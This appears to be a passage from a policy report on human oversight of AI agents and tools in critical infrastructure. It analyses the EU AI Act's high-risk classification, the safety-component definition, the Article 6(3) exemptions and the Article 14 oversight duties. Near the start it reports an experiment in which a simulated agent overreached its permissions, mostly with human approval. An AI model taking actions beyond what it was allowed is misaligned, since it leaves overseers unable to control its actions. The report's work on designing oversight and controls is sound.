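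A person's approval also adds little if the person knows only what the AI has told them. In March 2026, Amazon described an incident on its shopping site in which an engineer acted on inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let the error spread further than it should have. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss those incidents.

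Letting people write general rules in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval or an automated reviewer did. In most cases of overreach, a person had explicitly approved the action.

An engineer can supervise an agent without approving each step if its actions are slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic which suggest that experienced users let more actions run without approval but also interrupt the agent more often. An engineer has time to interrupt an agent that spends 20 minutes rewriting code, but not a deletion that takes one second, so the company has to prevent the deletion with permissions or make it reversible with a delay.

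The two approvers in the table then have a job that people can do well, because they see a few requests a year, each request shows what would be deleted, and they have days to decide. The company can test the approvers by occasionally having the agent request the deletion of a convincing copy of the live site. If they wrongly approve it, staff can practise recovering the data before the seven days run out.

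## European law: which infrastructure tasks make an AI system high-risk

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum rules for some uses of AI in infrastructure. It requires risk management and human oversight for AI systems that it classifies as *high-risk*. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and some fall on the *deployer*, which uses it. These rules don't apply to deleting the servers of the electricity company's website, so the company can decide for itself how many people must approve the deletion.

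A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a cableway, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. Point 2 covers AI systems that serve as *safety components* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

That leaves out much of what people usually call critical infrastructure. A learned controller in a chemical plant is not on the list, though product law might cover it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place AI in nuclear energy production outside point 2 because separate treaties and laws govern it. The road traffic category covers road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, so a robotaxi company would normally be outside too.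 Tools that classify emergency calls or dispatch ambulances have their own entry elsewhere in Annex III.

### When the rules start

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines for the standards, in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

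Article 111 of the Act largely exempts systems already in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A supplier that updates its model every few months will need to know which updates count as significant.

### What counts as a safety component

As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. *Recital 55*, an introductory paragraph explaining the Act's aims, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect its physical integrity or people's health and safety. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

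The European Commission's draft guidelines list six functions that make an AI system a safety component of infrastructure. These are detecting a dangerous situation, detecting a need for maintenance that would be dangerous to neglect, preventing harm, limiting harm, reducing the consequences of harm, and supervising another safety system. The harm must be physical. Tools that only inform people, organise work or optimise performance don't count, and neither do tools used solely for cybersecurity.

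The Commission gives much more weight to what a system protects than to the other half of the definition, what its failure endangers. For example, a load forecaster protects nothing, but its failure can lead an operator to overload a line.

A safety component is high-risk only if its user is a *critical entity*, an organisation that an EU member state has identified as critical under a separate directive. If two water companies used the same pressure monitor but only one had been identified as critical, the high-risk rules would apply only to that one.

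The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 July on its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The final version won't be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, as the Commission notes in the general part of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The draft is also older than the July regulation, so a company should check the definition of a safety component against the amended Act.

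### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its website for companies, gives examples of tasks that do and do not make an AI system high-risk. The table shows most of them.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load; managing trouble tickets |
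| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic; spotting heavy objects on weak bridges; translating between drivers and the control centre | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals; predicting maintenance |
| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
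| Electricity | Guarding the perimeter with cameras, radar and drone control; detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of likely outages; monitoring networks for cyberattacks |

The clearest examples are a fire alarm controller, which protects people directly, and software that sorts trouble tickets, which doesn't. The Commission excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes cybersecurity software that monitors a grid's communication networks and alerts security staff but cannot act on the equipment that controls the grid.

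Other examples are hard to reconcile. One grid anomaly detector is considered high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions. A second is not considered high-risk, because a human operator checks its findings and it only "enriches" the operator's decision, but an operator would presumably check the first detector's findings too. The translation tool only passes on information, yet it is high-risk because drivers and the control centre need to understand each other.

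The Commission also draws opposite conclusions from the fact that infrastructure can function without a tool. It excludes a road maintenance predictor partly for this reason, but it calls the bridge detector, which isn't needed to manage bridges either, an additional safety component "comparable to an emergency button". Emergency equipment is often unnecessary for normal operation, so whether a system can function without a tool is a poor test of whether the tool protects anyone.

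### The Article 6(3) exemptions

A provider can exempt an otherwise high-risk tool that meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The conditions are meant to cover tools that do not materially influence decisions. The table lists the Act's conditions, with infrastructure examples added for illustration.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Putting crews' outage notices into a standard form | Ranking the notices by urgency |
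| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging a contradiction in an engineer's completed switching plan | Replacing it with a substantially different plan |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Showing a supervisor that last month's shutdowns differed from earlier ones | Proposing a decision in a live case |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the manual pages about a pressure alarm | Recommending whether to shut down |

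The provider itself judges whether a condition applies. It must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database, and authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a tool to avoid the rules. A tool cannot be exempt if it profiles people, for example by predicting how well individual operators will perform. A tool also loses its exemption if it forms part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a high-risk decision. The European Commission also applies this rule to AI agents that work together.

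Providers can't gain an exemption just by adding a person who approves the output. The Commission says that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses, and can only help to show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

The exemptions will seldom matter for infrastructure. A tool that only files documents probably isn't a safety component, so it doesn't need an exemption, and a tool that directly protects people usually does more than the exemptions allow. The Commission says that none of the exemptions apply to the fire alarm controller.

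Article 6(3) is the part of the classification rules closest to task analysis, because the provider has to examine what the tool does within a decision. But a tool that meets a condition is exempt without any separate assessment of the harm it could do. For example, the tool that standardises outage notices performs a narrow procedural task, but it could change "line 12" to "line 21". Line 12 would then appear to be in service, and an operator could switch it on and kill someone in the crew working on it.

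### Three tools classified

A water company might use AI to monitor the pressure in a large pipe and stop the pumps if the pressure rises too far. If the company is a critical entity, this tool is almost certainly high-risk. Detecting a danger and triggering a safe stop are both on the Commission's list of safety functions, and water pressure monitoring is one of the recital's examples.

The best argument against that label would be that a mechanical relief valve protects the pipe even if the AI fails. The Commission says a classification should take account of backup systems that could prevent the harm. A hazard analyst would check whether the valve could handle the full flow of the pumps and when it was last tested. The analyst would also consider false shutdowns, which damage nothing but can leave homes without water.

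The grid recommender, which proposes switching plans for an operator to approve, is harder to classify, but it is probably not high-risk under the draft. The Commission excludes a tool that warns the control room of likely outages, because the tool does not act by itself and is one precaution among several. It also excludes an assistant that gives recommendations and predicts energy consumption. Protective relays work independently of all these tools.

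But a recommender meant to keep lines within their limits also supports decisions about load distribution, much like the high-risk anomaly detector. If an authority classified it as high-risk, the exemption for preparatory tasks would not cover it, because the Commission, in explaining that exemption, says a specific recommendation plays "a decisive role" in a decision. It is difficult to see why a recommendation would be decisive there but only enrich the operator's options in a grid control room.

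In its reasoning about outage warnings, the Commission also considers only one kind of error, a false warning, which it says creates no outage. It doesn't discuss a missing warning, which could lead an operator who has come to rely on the tool to do nothing. A false recommendation differs from both, because an operator who follows it may overload a line that was previously safe.

The maintenance predictor for the water company's generators may or may not be high-risk. The Commission lists detecting worn parts as a safety function, but it places both of its examples of predictive maintenance, for roads and gas pipelines, outside the high-risk category because other safeguards continue to work without the prediction.

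The classification of the generator failure predictor depends on whether the company keeps its routine inspections. If it does, the predictor is one precaution among several and probably not high-risk. If the company cancels inspections because the predictor has raised no alert, the predictor becomes the main way of finding a failing generator, and the reason for excluding it from the high-risk category no longer applies, even though the software is the same.

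The tool's legal classification may not change when a water company cancels inspections, because the provider classifies the tool before selling it, based on its intended purpose. The provider's instructions might even tell customers to keep inspecting. Under Article 25, a company that changes a tool's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It isn't clear that cancelling inspections would count as such a change, so the supplier and the water company could each believe that no high-risk duties apply to them.

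Even then, a failed generator might not cause the kind of harm the Commission has in mind. The Commission separates physical harm from effects on the availability of a service, and the water company's main hazard is homes losing water because the pumps have no power. However, Recital 55 lists disruption of social and economic life among the reasons for regulating these systems, alongside danger to life and health.

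### What Articles 9, 14 and 26 require

If the pressure monitor is high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to run a risk management process for as long as the monitor is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a technician disabling the monitor after several false shutdowns.

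The provider then has to reduce the risks, first through design as far as technically feasible, then through controls, information and training. It must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and judge any remaining risk acceptable. This process is similar to the worksheet for the generator, but the Act sets no standard pass mark and does not require the provider to list the tasks around the tool. A provider could conclude that the model detects high pressure without checking whether the night shift knows what to do after the pumps stop.

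Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and ignore or reverse it. They must also have a stop button or similar way to halt the system in a safe state.

For a controller that moves valves, stopping the AI is usually a step towards safety. For the pressure monitor, it removes the protection while the pumps keep running. A sensible requirement would therefore be:

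> When anyone turns off the AI monitor, a conventional pressure switch takes over within one second. If the pressure switch does not respond, the pumps stop.

Human approval would also come too late if a pressure surge can burst the pipe in a few seconds. The Act partly allows for this by requiring oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. People can oversee the monitor without approving each shutdown, by testing it, reviewing shutdowns afterwards and deciding when it is safe to restart.

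Under Article 26, the water company, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. The company must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. As with the stop button, suspending the monitor is safe only if something else protects the pipe.

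The company must also keep the system's logs, if it controls them, for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months may be enough to investigate a pressure surge but would be too short for a maintenance predictor. At North Hyde, the warning about the transformer came more than six years before the fire.

These duties give the company a legal reason to test human oversight, and a regulator a reason to ask for the results. None of them guarantees that oversight works, as the evidence from emergency calls shows.

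### Should more tools be high-risk?

The European Commission defends a short list as targeted and proportionate, and says it avoids unnecessary burdens for most AI systems. This argument has some merit, because a demand forecaster that helps a small electricity company plan repairs can make the grid safer, and the company might go without it if using it brought the full set of high-risk duties. People also have more time to correct a forecast than a mistake by a fire alarm controller, which often leaves them none. If nearly every tool in a control room were high-risk, authorities' limited staff would have less time to examine each one.

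A narrow category is also easier to apply in advance. A provider knows what it designed its product to do, but it can't know how every customer will arrange its shifts, inspections and backup equipment. If the high-risk label depended on these arrangements, the provider might have to classify the same product separately for each customer.

The most serious objection is that the draft excludes most tools that advise grid operators, even though automation bias is a danger mainly when people act on a machine's output. The requirement to help people stay aware of automation bias would therefore apply to the pressure monitor, which acts before anybody can be misled, but probably not to the switching recommender.

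The argument that a tool is only one precaution among several can also fail when a company applies it to several tools. Suppose a water company replaces three independent checks on its generators with three AI tools that all read the same vibration sensor. As with the chemical plant's layers of protection, a fault in that sensor could defeat all three, yet each supplier could still truthfully call its tool one precaution among three. The Commission assesses AI systems as a whole when they are configured to work together, but three tools bought separately might not qualify.

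It would be better to judge each advisory tool by what happens if it fails unnoticed, and by whether a safeguard that uses different data would still prevent the harm. Making every advisory tool high-risk would put a weekly planning forecast under the same duties as a shutdown system. The Commission already considers backup systems, so it could add to the final guidelines that a backup counts only if it is independent of the AI and regularly tested. It could also include an example of a maintenance predictor that becomes high-risk when inspections stop.

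An infrastructure company doesn't have to wait for that. The Commission notes that a critical entity can use its contract to require a supplier to meet the high-risk rules, without revealing that the government has identified it as critical. The electricity company could do the same for its recommender, whether or not the law classes it as high-risk, and could also require the independent meter check and the simulator trial in the contract.
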